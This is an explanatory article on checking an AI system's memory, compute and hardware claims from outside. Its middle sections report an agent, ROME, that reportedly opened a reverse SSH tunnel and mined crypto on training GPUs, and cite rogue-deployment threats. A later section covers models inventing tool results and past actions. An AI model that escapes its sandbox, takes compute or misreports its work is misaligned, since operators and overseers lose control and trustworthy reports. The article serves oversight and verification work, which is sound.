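# Checking an AI system's memory and computing footprint from outside

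## What are an AI system's memory and computing footprint, and how large should they be?

An AI system's footprint is the memory, computation, electricity and network traffic it uses. Its operator, the party that runs the hardware or the system, makes claims about that footprint in several settings. A company tells customers which model answers their requests. A laboratory may have to tell a government how much computation it used to train a model. States that agreed to limit AI development would have to convince each other that their data centres were complying.

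O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* why hardware attracts so much of this interest. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but chips are physical objects that some parties have and others lack, and only a few companies make the advanced ones. They argue that outsiders should be able to confirm how an operator allocates its computing resources, using methods that protect trade secrets and private data.

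Any outside check of an AI system's footprint begins with an estimate of how large the footprint should be. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication, but a wrong input can make the result wrong by a factor of eight or even fifty, so the checker needs to know what each number stands for.

### Four meanings of "memory"

A large language model processes text as tokens, each about as long as a short word. In such a system, "memory" can mean four different things, ranging in size from kilobytes to terabytes.

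The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, usually called parameters when people count them. They are the same for every user, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

The key-value cache is the model's working memory during a conversation. For every token, each layer of the model computes lists of numbers called keys and values. To produce the next token, the layer compares another list, the query, with the keys of all the tokens so far and averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with each token, and each conversation needs its own.

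The context window is the greatest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Mistral (2026), a French AI company, lists a window of one million tokens for its model Large 4. vLLM is a widely used open-source program that runs models. Its set-up guide for a smaller Mistral model, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, notes that the configuration file lists a million positions but Mistral recommends 256K, which a single option in the launch command sets. Nobody can tell from the advertised window how much memory is in use.

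Some products also keep notes from one conversation to the next. In the simplest design, these are ordinary text in a database. The software looks up a few facts about the user and places them ahead of the new conversation, where they become tokens like any others. Five hundred tokens of notes take about two kilobytes as text. *KV-LTM* (2026) describes a design for personal assistants that saves the key-value caches themselves, which take far more space. On a model that stores 131,072 bytes per token, a fixed instruction of 500 tokens takes 65.5 MB. The paper puts this at about 0.005 percent of the state saved in a year, which implies a yearly total of more than a terabyte.

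### Chips, operations, training and inference

AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026). HBM is the fast memory attached to the chip, and a model's weights must be stored there for the model to run at full speed. Data move between HBM and the chip's arithmetic units at up to 3.35 TB per second. This rate, the memory bandwidth, limits how fast a model can generate text. The H100 performs up to 989.5 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on two-byte numbers, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

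Compute, the amount of computation available or used, comes in FLOP or in chip-hours. Training spends it on producing or changing a model's weights, and inference spends it on running the finished model to get answers. The two have different memory profiles. Training software holds a correction for every weight, usually along with running averages of past corrections, and together these commonly take several times the space of the weights. For inference, *HeadInfer* (2025) uses a simple sum:

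total memory = weights + key-value cache + activations

Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation in progress. They are often the smallest term, and what follows leaves them out.

### Estimating the memory of a large model

The first term follows from two numbers:

weight memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Mistral reports that Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters in total. Assuming each parameter is stored in one byte, the weights take 1.05 TB. An NVIDIA H200 has 141 GB of memory, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute. If the model runs on these chips, it needs at least eight to hold the weights, which leaves 78 GB of their 1,128 GB free. The model also has an image encoder of 1.6 billion parameters, which at one byte each take 1.6 GB, too little to change the number of chips needed.

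The cache formula has more factors:

cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 covers keys and values. A head is one of several parallel units that do the comparing within a layer, and its dimension is the length of the list it works with. Suppose a model has 60 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions, stored at one byte per number. Each token adds 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 122,880 bytes, so a million tokens take about 123 GB. All the figures in this example are assumed, and none describes Large 4.

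If a model of Large 4's size did have such a cache, eight H200s could not serve even one conversation of a million tokens. The spare 78 GB would hold about 635,000 tokens, enough for one long conversation or about 63 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. To serve the full million tokens, the operator would need to add a ninth chip or store the weights in a smaller format.

Real deployments leave more slack than this. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends eight H200s for an older Mistral model with 675 billion parameters stored at one byte each. Five would hold the weights, so using eight leaves about 450 GB, or 40 percent of the total, for caches and temporary workspace. Finding 40 percent of the memory free of weights is therefore not unusual in itself. The amount of cache space wasted also depends on how the software allocates it. Singh cites measurements in which programs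 that reserved cache space in advance wasted 60 to 80 percent of it, while programs that allocate it in small blocks wasted less than 4 percent.

### Estimating training compute in two ways

One estimate counts operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Singh gives about 2 FLOP per parameter for one forward pass, in which the model processes a token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training is therefore usually estimated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This rule of thumb leaves out the part of attention that grows with context length.

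The other estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice.

The two should roughly agree, and a gap between them needs an explanation. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters for any one token (explained below), so if the training text came to 30 trillion tokens, the operation count is 6 × 52 billion × 30 trillion, or about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip peaks at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on one-byte numbers and runs at 30 percent utilisation, the cluster would finish in about 19 days. Only the chip count and the parameter count come from Mistral.

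Suppose the operator had declared 90 days of the whole cluster for this one run. The machine-based estimate would then be 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times the operation count. The difference could come from more training text than the outsider assumed, poor utilisation, or runs that crashed and started over. It could also come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives scores; Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports three weeks of it between the preview and the final version. Or the operator might have used the chips for something else. Both estimates are below 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run.

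The peak rate depends on the number format, so it is easy to get wrong. According to NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, its Blackwell Ultra chips reach 15 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a four-bit format called NVFP4, three times their rate on one-byte numbers. At that peak, the 19 days would shrink to about six if utilisation stayed the same, but it probably would not. In a standard training benchmark, 512 Blackwell Ultra chips using the four-bit format finished only 1.9 times as fast as 512 earlier Blackwell chips using one-byte numbers.

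### Precision

When an operator's figure is far below the estimate, the most common innocent reason is quantisation, which means storing each number in fewer bits. A trillion-parameter model needs 2 TB at two bytes per parameter but, in theory, only 0.5 TB at half a byte.

For NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model Nemotron 3 Ultra, the simple formula predicts a size of 1,100 GB at two bytes per parameter, within 2 percent of the 1,121 GB that NVIDIA reports in a technical post. The version labelled four-bit is 352.3 GB, 28 percent more than the predicted 275 GB, because NVIDIA chose the format layer by layer. It stored most of the model at four bits per parameter, some parts at one byte, and the layers where lower precision reduces accuracy most at two bytes.

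Large 4 shows the same pattern. Lautier puts the four-bit version at about 610 GB. The sizes Lautier gives for two- and one-bit versions by Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, are also well above the simple product. The table's last column uses the reported size where there is one and leaves no room for a cache.

| Nominal format | Parameters × bytes | Reported size | Fewest chips of 141 GB |
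|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2,100 GB | | 15 |
| 1 byte | 1,050 GB | | 8 |
| 4 bits | 525 GB | about 610 GB | 5 |
| 2 bits | 263 GB | 302–378 GB | 3 |
| 1 bit | 131 GB | 233 GB | 2 |

The same model can take up 2.1 TB or a ninth of that, depending on its format. The smaller versions are not equivalent to the original, and Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much the heaviest compression reduces quality. An operator who reports a very small figure should therefore be able to name the format.

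Two figures for the same memory footprint can differ only because they use different units. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) calculates that the small model Vicuna-7B needs a cache of 5,242,880,000 bytes for 10,000 tokens. It reports this as 4.88 GB because it divides by 1,024³, but in decimal gigabytes the cache is 5.24 GB. For 1.05 TB of weights, the same difference in units changes the figure by about 70 GB, which is nearly all the spare memory in the eight-chip example.

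### Mixture of experts

Most of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The operator has to keep all the experts in memory because the next token may be routed to any of them, but each token uses only a small part of the model. Memory therefore scales with the total parameter count, while compute per token scales with the active count, which is the number of parameters each token uses.

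A model's total parameter count can be many times its active count. The models compared in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* range from GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion total parameters and 18 billion active, to Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash activates 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters, about 3 percent. Multiplying Large 4's total count by 6 and by the number of training tokens would overstate its training compute twentyfold. Conversely, someone who concludes from a model's speed or price that it must be small might expect a few dozen gigabytes of weights when there is a terabyte.

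### What shrinks a cache

The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's architecture. Many models let several query heads share one key-value head. Meta's Llama-3-70B, for example, has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that counting query heads instead of key-value heads makes a 128,000-token conversation appear to need 336 GB, when it needs about 42 GB. For DeepSeek-V3, the same error inflates the estimate 57 times, because the model stores a compressed summary of the keys and values and rebuilds what it needs from that summary.

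Layer counts can mislead in the same way. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, but *Minima-KV* (2026) counts only 16 that keep a growing cache. The others keep a fixed-size state for each conversation. Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B combines both savings, and *KV-LTM* puts its cache at 8,064 bytes per token, plus a fixed amount per session. A million tokens take about 8 GB, compared with 328 GB for Llama-3-70B, when both models store each number in two bytes.

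The size of a model's cache also depends on the software that runs the model. *KV-LTM* points out that a program may keep DeepSeek-V2-Lite's cache in its compressed form, at 31,104 bytes per token, or unpacked, at 276,480, which is almost nine times as large. Both sizes are correct, so an inspector who has only the model's specification cannot tell which to expect.

Singh collects the remaining savings in one extended formula:

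cache = architecture × bytes per number × share of tokens kept × context length ÷ sharing × (1 + waste)

"Architecture" stands for 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension. Caches can be quantised, just as weights can. Storing the invented model's cache at four bits halves it from 123 GB to 61 GB. Some programs also discard tokens that the model seems unlikely to need again. Singh cites a method that keeps about a quarter of the tokens and nearly matches the full cache on long-text benchmarks. Combining this method with four-bit storage reduces the cache for a million tokens to 15 GB. However, discarded tokens can't be recovered, and performance drops abruptly on tasks that depend on a detail that could be anywhere in the text.

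Conversations can share part of the cache without losing any information. Many open with the same instructions, so the software can compute and store the cache for that opening once. With the invented model, the cache for a 10,000-token opening takes 1.23 GB. Without sharing, a thousand simultaneous users would need 1.23 TB for it, which is more than the weights of Large 4 take at one byte per weight. Price lists reflect the saving. Mistral, for example, charges $0.70 for a million input tokens, but $0.07 if they are already in the cache.

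Moving the cache off the chip, by contrast, reduces the memory used on the chip but not the total. *HeadInfer* reports a 500 GB cache with only about 3.9 GB on the GPU at any moment and the rest in the host computer's ordinary memory. A claim about memory is therefore hard to test until the operator says which memory it covers.

### Who is checking

How much of this arithmetic an outsider can do depends on their access. A customer using an app or a programming interface sees answers, delays, prices and advertised limits. If the developer has published the weights, as Mistral has with Large 4, the customer can also read the layer and head counts from the configuration file and apply both memory formulas. The results describe the published model, but the provider may be running a different one. For a closed model, the customer has to guess even the parameter count.

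An observer outside the building cannot see the model, but can look at power lines, cooling equipment and records of chip purchases. These help the observer estimate the number of chips and, through the chip-hour formula, the most computation the site could have done in a given period. They do not show what the computation was for. The observer could conceivably establish that a site houses about 3,800 GPUs, but would still not know whether they had trained one model or several.

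An inspector inside the building can read meters and logs, question staff and connect equipment, as far as the operator or the law permits. The formulas are most useful here because the inspector can compare their results with what the machines contain. If an operator declares that eight H200s run Large 4 at one byte per parameter, the inspector can ask what fills the other 78 GB. A cache should grow as conversations lengthen, at a rate set by the model's configuration and the serving software, and the software should be able to release it when the conversations end.

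## Why is unexplained computing capacity a warning sign?

An inspector can extend the eight-chip example to a whole data centre by adding up the computing that the declared work should need and comparing the total with what the machines used. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator's declared work accounts for 600,000 of these, and the chips were idle for another 90,000. For the remaining 30,000 chip-hours, about 4 percent of the total, the chips were busy with no declared work to explain it.

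Thirty thousand H100-hours are enough to train or run a substantial model. At 40 percent utilisation, they yield about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would train a model of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They would also keep five eight-chip servers running all month, each with 640 GB of memory, just enough for the four-bit version of Mistral's Large 4.

### More use than the operator declared

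Unexplained computing capacity may mean that the operator trained a model without declaring it, for example to avoid a reporting rule. It may also mean that someone, such as an employee or an intruder, is using the chips without permission, perhaps to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital coins by performing enormous numbers of calculations).

The chips may also be running a rogue deployment. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines this as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An agent is a model that acts by itself, for instance by writing and running code. METR judges that agents inside four large companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

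The size of the gap hints at its cause. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, while a rogue agent needs only enough chips to hold one copy of its model. The operator's behaviour may also point to the cause. A company hiding a training run wants the inspector to stop looking, while one with an intruder or a rogue agent made an honest mistake in its declaration and has its own reasons to find the cause.

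### More output than the hardware allows, or less hardware than claimed

Sometimes a provider's output is too large for the machines it has declared. Suppose a provider says it serves a model with 52 billion active parameters from eight H100s. Each token takes about 104 billion FLOP, two for each active parameter. Even at their peak rate on two-byte numbers, eight H100s could process no more than 76,000 tokens per second, or 6.6 billion a day. If the provider processes 20 billion tokens a day, it needs at least 25 H100s.

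If a provider bills for more tokens than its declared chips appear able to process, the inspector first has to subtract tokens that came from a cache and check whether the chips used a faster number format. If an excess remains, the provider may be renting chips elsewhere or running a site it didn't declare. It may also be serving a smaller model than it says, which would need less computation per token.

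The undisclosed computing resources may belong to someone else. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes underground shops that resell stolen access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Google calls them "LLM Mixers". Such a seller can supply a large amount of model output without owning any chips.

A footprint can also be smaller than the provider's claim implies. If a provider says it runs a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter and its servers hold only 100 GB of weights, it is probably serving a different, usually cheaper, model than the one it names, which is called model substitution. At 600 GB, a four-bit version of the right model is more likely, though customers may still object to that for a different reason. Companies may also exaggerate their chip counts to impress investors, or understate their training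 budgets to look efficient.

### A copied model still needs chips

Exfiltration means copying weights or other protected data out of their authorised systems, and it takes almost no computation. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 is about 1.05 TB, which fits on one large hard drive and could be transferred over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 14 minutes. But to get answers from the stolen weights at a useful speed, the thief has to load them into the memory of AI chips.

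Unexplained computing use can be a trace of exfiltration, even when nobody noticed the copying. In Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, researchers at the security company Symantec say, "Running a model always costs someone money." A thief with a data centre has to hide the copied model among the centre's declared work. A thief who rents chips has to give the cloud company some explanation for them. If the copy runs on the victim's own machines, the unexplained use appears in the victim's records.

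However, running a stolen model may leave only a tiny trace in computing use. The most heavily compressed version of Large 4 takes 233 GB and fits on two H200s, or 0.2 percent of the chips at a thousand-chip site. A thief who stores the weights for later leaves no trace in computing use. Unexplained capacity of the right size also doesn't show that anyone copied the model, since many other jobs could account for it.

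### The ROME case

*Let It Flow* (2025) is a technical report on how a research group linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba built a coding agent called ROME. It describes how the agent diverted chips from its own training. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), ROME has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would fit on a single H100.

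The group trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agent's code from other systems. Alibaba Cloud's firewall then flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The team at first suspected an ordinary security fault, either misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder. This was a sensible guess, because a firewall shows the source and destination of traffic but not why a program sent it. The violations then recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

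The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with the system's other measurements and records of the agent's training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. According to the model's logs, the agent started the steps that led to the traffic, although it had not been instructed to take them and did not need them to complete its tasks.

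In one instance, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from inside a network to an outside computer, which can then send commands back through it. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop such a tunnel. The team also found that GPUs meant for training had been used to mine cryptocurrency.

*Let It Flow* reports that the first sign of the agent's cryptocurrency mining came from network traffic, not from the training curves, the graphs that track a model's progress. It mentions no alarm about missing GPU time. A miner normally has to exchange data with other computers to earn anything, but a hidden training run can continue for weeks using data already stored on site, so a firewall would have much less to flag.

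All of this comes from the team's own account. The passage does not give the number of GPUs, the duration or the amount mined, and it does not reproduce the logs. It is also unclear which model was acting. The passage attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but appears in the report's section on preparing training data, some of which the team produced by having stronger models, including Claude, carry out tasks.

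No outsider has publicly confirmed the events. Alibaba and the researchers did not immediately respond to questions from The Block or from Axios for its article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). A post on X that readers attributed to Alibaba gave a milder account, in which a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use had simulated a miner inside an isolated sandbox, with no external effects. That account is hard to reconcile with a tunnel to an outside address. The OECD's incident database entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and adds no evidence.

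The agent's motive is even less certain. The Block writes that ROME apparently decided more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. *Let It Flow* describes the behaviour only as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, and shows no reasoning by the agent about money. Even by the team's account, ROME was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because the team had started the agent and knew it was running, and only the mining and network activity were unauthorised.

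### People who steal AI capacity

There is much more public evidence of people stealing AI capacity. This is usually called "LLMjacking", a name the security company Sysdig says it coined in 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. The thief uses stolen passwords or access keys to run models at the victim's expense, or finds a model server that anyone can reach.

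Google's security firm Mandiant handled several such cases in 2026. Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some of them, and reached $1 million in the worst before anyone stopped the abuse. Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, requires no password by default. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) reports that the internet security companies SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama in 130 countries.

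Symantec studied the thieves with a decoy server that imitated an unprotected AI model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses before Symantec published its findings on October 21, 2026. In one request, the operators of an attack program sent their full instructions, believing a real model would carry them out. The instructions came with about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model was to look for new targets, steal passwords and databases, and install cryptocurrency miners.

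A day later, a request from another address contained a script for installing a miner. The script seemed to target servers that handle video from cameras, and it hid the miner in a file called ".trace".

The decoy did not run the tools or the script, so it recorded what the attackers wanted to do but not what they achieved. Most of the 127,000 requests were scans for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed configuration files. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec does not say how many attackers there were or how many victims they compromised.

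Small thefts of computing capacity are hard to detect. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief who uses 2 billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while a more modest one may go unnoticed. On a model with 52 billion active parameters, 2 billion tokens a day would occupy only about eight H100s at 30 percent utilisation. The customer who pays the bill would probably notice this, but an inspector who watches only the total for a thousand-chip data centre could easily miss it.

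### Innocent explanations

Ordinary operations could produce the whole gap of 30,000 chip-hours. A scheduling program may count a chip as busy from the moment somebody reserves it. In reinforcement learning, for example, chips reserved for updating the weights may sit idle while other chips generate the practice attempts, yet still be logged as busy.

Retries can use even more. When a training run crashes, the operator restarts it from the last saved copy and repeats the work done since then. If a run on all 1,000 chips crashed 20 times in a month and lost two hours of work each time, it would waste 40,000 chip-hours. An operator who declared only the computation that went into the finished model would leave out all of these uses without meaning to deceive.

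Misconfiguration is another common cause, such as when someone forgets to switch off a test server or runs a job under the wrong project's name. The meters may also be wrong or measure something other than what the inspector assumes. Common monitoring tools report the share of time a GPU was doing anything at all, so a GPU can show 100 percent while performing a small fraction of the operations it could. A 4 percent error in the total is enough to create the gap in the example or hide a real one.

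### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an inspector has a test that detects 99 percent of hidden work and raises a false alarm on only 1 percent of innocent chip-days, a chip-day being one chip running for one day. Suppose also that 1 chip-day in 1,000 contains undeclared work. Among 100,000 chip-days, 100 contain hidden work, and the test catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are innocent, but 1 percent of them, or 999, also set off the alarm. The inspector gets 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are right:

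99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9 percent

The result depends mostly on how rare hidden work is and how often the test raises a false alarm. Improving detection hardly changes it.

| Chip-days with hidden work | Detection | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

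A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If both tests have the rates in the example and the inspector counts only chip-days that both flag, about 91 percent of the alarms are correct. If both rely on the same faulty meter, the second adds little. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has moved toward combining tests. In April 2026 it replaced a rule that looked for the typical start-up commands of mining programs with one that combines several signs of mining, according to its *Crypto miner process observed*.

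Repeated alarms on the same machines can also help an inspector distinguish a hidden training run from random errors. A hidden run on 100 chips for ten days should trigger about 990 alarms on the same machines, while random errors would be scattered across the site. But a single badly configured server can also raise an alarm every day, so the inspector still has to find out what the machines were doing.

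An anomaly therefore justifies an investigation but does not establish what happened. Alibaba Cloud's *CWPP security alerts* similarly advises users to check whether activity that its server-security service labels "suspicious" is a scheduled operation, and to treat it as urgent if it is not. For an AI data centre, the inspector would ask which program ran on which chips, who or what started it, and whether the times match the job records, the network traffic and, for an agent, its logs. If the operator can name the job and produce records that fit, the anomaly is explained. If the records for those hours are missing, the inspector has reason to examine the machines directly.

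## Can an AI system's own claims about its memory and hardware be trusted?

The easiest way to investigate an anomaly is to ask the AI system what hardware it is running on and what it has been doing. Chatbots and agents readily answer such questions, but a language model cannot directly observe the chips that run it.

A model produces text by multiplying its weights by numbers that represent the conversation so far. The amount of free memory on the chip and the number of other machines in the building are not inputs to this calculation. If an operator moves a model from H200s to another kind of chip, its answers stay the same apart from small rounding differences. Any correct statement about the hardware in a model's output therefore has to come from text in its training data, its instructions or the output of its tools.

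Training data are a poor source of information about a model's hardware, because the developer collects most of them before deciding which machines will run the finished model. The instructions a model receives can be more recent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the instructions that its software places before each conversation, and these include the names and release dates of current Claude models. A model that correctly names its own family may only be repeating its instructions.

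Tools give an AI system the most current information about hardware, but often about the wrong machine. When an agent runs a command that lists memory and processors, the command usually runs in a sandbox, which may be on a different computer from the GPUs that run the model. An agent that reports 16 GB of memory may be right about the sandbox while the model's weights take up a terabyte elsewhere.

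The operator writes the instructions and controls the tools, so it can also supply false figures. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to say things it knows are false. An operator who wants to mislead an inspector might get the model to help.

### Can models observe themselves at all?

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a self-report to be grounded, meaning that changing the property it describes would change the report. A true statement can fail this test, as when a model calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it was trained to say so and not because it inspected its own structure, an example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). An inspector could apply the same test to hardware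 by having the operator move the model to a different server without telling it. If the model describes the same machine as before, it did not get its answer by measuring the hardware.

Research on whether models can accurately report their own internal states, which are much closer to them than their hardware is, has produced mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour. This model predicted the behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it, so the first seems to have had some information that an observer lacked. But Song and colleagues found that when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

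*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes inducing a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. The researchers could still detect the state at the point where the answer formed, and they could train the model to name it without error. But when they only asked about it, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. If a model can fail to report a state that is shaping its answers, there is little reason to expect it to report accurately on the hardware around it.

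### o3 and the laptop

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In over 1,000 conversations, people and automated agents looked for false claims about what the model had done. In 71 of them, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and named a specific machine, such as a 2021 MacBook Pro, although it had no laptop. That is at most 7 percent of the conversations, and the rate in ordinary use was probably lower because the testers were looking for such claims.

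Transluce proposed several explanations without establishing which was right. Some apply to any language model, which may invent plausible details or go along with a user's assumption that it can run code. Others concern how OpenAI trained and ran its reasoning models. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers gives a model little reward for admitting that it cannot do something. A model trained with a code tool may also act as if it still had the tool when it is missing.

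The last explanation is a gap in the conversation record. o3 reasoned in hidden text before answering, and the software removed that text before the next turn. When a user asked how o3 had obtained a number, the model no longer had access to its working, so it had to admit this or make up a method. Any model has the same problem when asked about past actions that are missing from the record it can read.

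### Do newer models still invent actions?

AI models still sometimes claim results from tools that never ran, though several developers report large improvements. How often this happens also depends on the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined runs by 13 agents, mostly built on older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5 percent of runs reported a tool's results when no tool had run. Much of this came from the test program, which stopped as soon as it found a final answer. If a model wrote a tool request and an answer together, the program accepted the answer and never ran the tool.

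These fabrications are hard to spot from the answers alone. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4 percent when Gurram graded it by matching words in its answers, but 5.6 percent when he compared the answers with the tool calls and the correct values.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what happens when the tool does run but returns nothing usable. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the processor use of a particular server. Given instructions like those in a commercial product, the model asserted a value the tool had not supplied, or gave a false reason for withholding one, in 14.1 percent of its answers. This never happened when the tool returned an error message, but the rate was 45.3 percent when the tool returned the status "ok" with the value blacked out.

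The same could happen when an agent reads a memory meter. If the operator has blocked the meter, the agent will probably answer honestly when it gets an error message, but it may invent a number when the reply is marked "ok" and the figure is missing. Sethi and colleagues also cut the rate from 14.1 to 0.87 percent by adding one sentence that required the model to state whether retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering.

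Anthropic's tests of more recent models include prompts that ask for tools the model does not have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of those tests, Claude Mythos Preview avoided pretending to have the tools in 84.8 percent of cases, compared with 26.0 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that counts how often a model falsely claims, during coding, that it completed an action, had access to a tool or was still working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to elicit dishonesty, so the rates do not describe normal use.

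An outsider cannot easily check these figures. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that Astra is a third as likely as Sol to misstate its capabilities, and lists hallucination rates of 4.2 and 12.2 percent, apparently from the same test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the announcement temporarily showed 2 and 9.4 percent, a nearly fivefold difference, before the original figures returned. Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card does not give the number of test items, so readers cannot work out how much of such a change could be due to chance.

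Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). These tests do not cover the models the companies have released since, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Testing a claimed context length

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a context window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. A customer can test this claim by planting facts in a long text and asking for them at the end. Each fact should contain a random string, as in "the key to the Ardley storeroom has the tag 7KQ2M9XD", so that the model can't supply it from general knowledge. The customer then varies the distance between the fact and the question to find where recall fails.

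Suppose the customer prepares 20 texts of 900,000 tokens, each with facts at five depths, and asks for each fact in a separate request. The first request for each text costs $7.20. If the other four reuse the cached text at TecAdmin's listed rate of $0.20 per million tokens, they cost about $0.18 each. The whole test costs about $160, excluding the model's answers and any charge for storing the cache.

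The table shows three invented sets of results. In the first, the software passes only the last 400,000 tokens to the model. In the second, the model receives everything but has imperfect recall. In the third, the software replaces all but the last 100,000 tokens with a summary.

| Tokens between fact and question | Text cut off | Imperfect recall | Older text summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
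| 300,000 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 500,000 | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 700,000 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 850,000 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Published results often look like the middle column. One of OpenAI's tests hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks the model for a particular one. Sol scored 91.5 percent on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8 percent on those of 512,000 to a million. Astra scored 100 and 96.3 percent. Sol's lower score on the longer conversations does not show that anyone shortened them, since a model can receive the requested item and still fail to find it.

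A sharp drop to zero is stronger evidence. If a model really had a 74 percent chance of finding each fact, the chance of it missing 20 in a row would be

0.26²⁰ ≈ 2 in a trillion

This rules out bad luck, but the software may still have passed the whole text to the model. A model trained mainly on shorter texts can fail almost completely to recall facts beyond a certain distance. The serving software may also have discarded the planted facts from the key-value cache.

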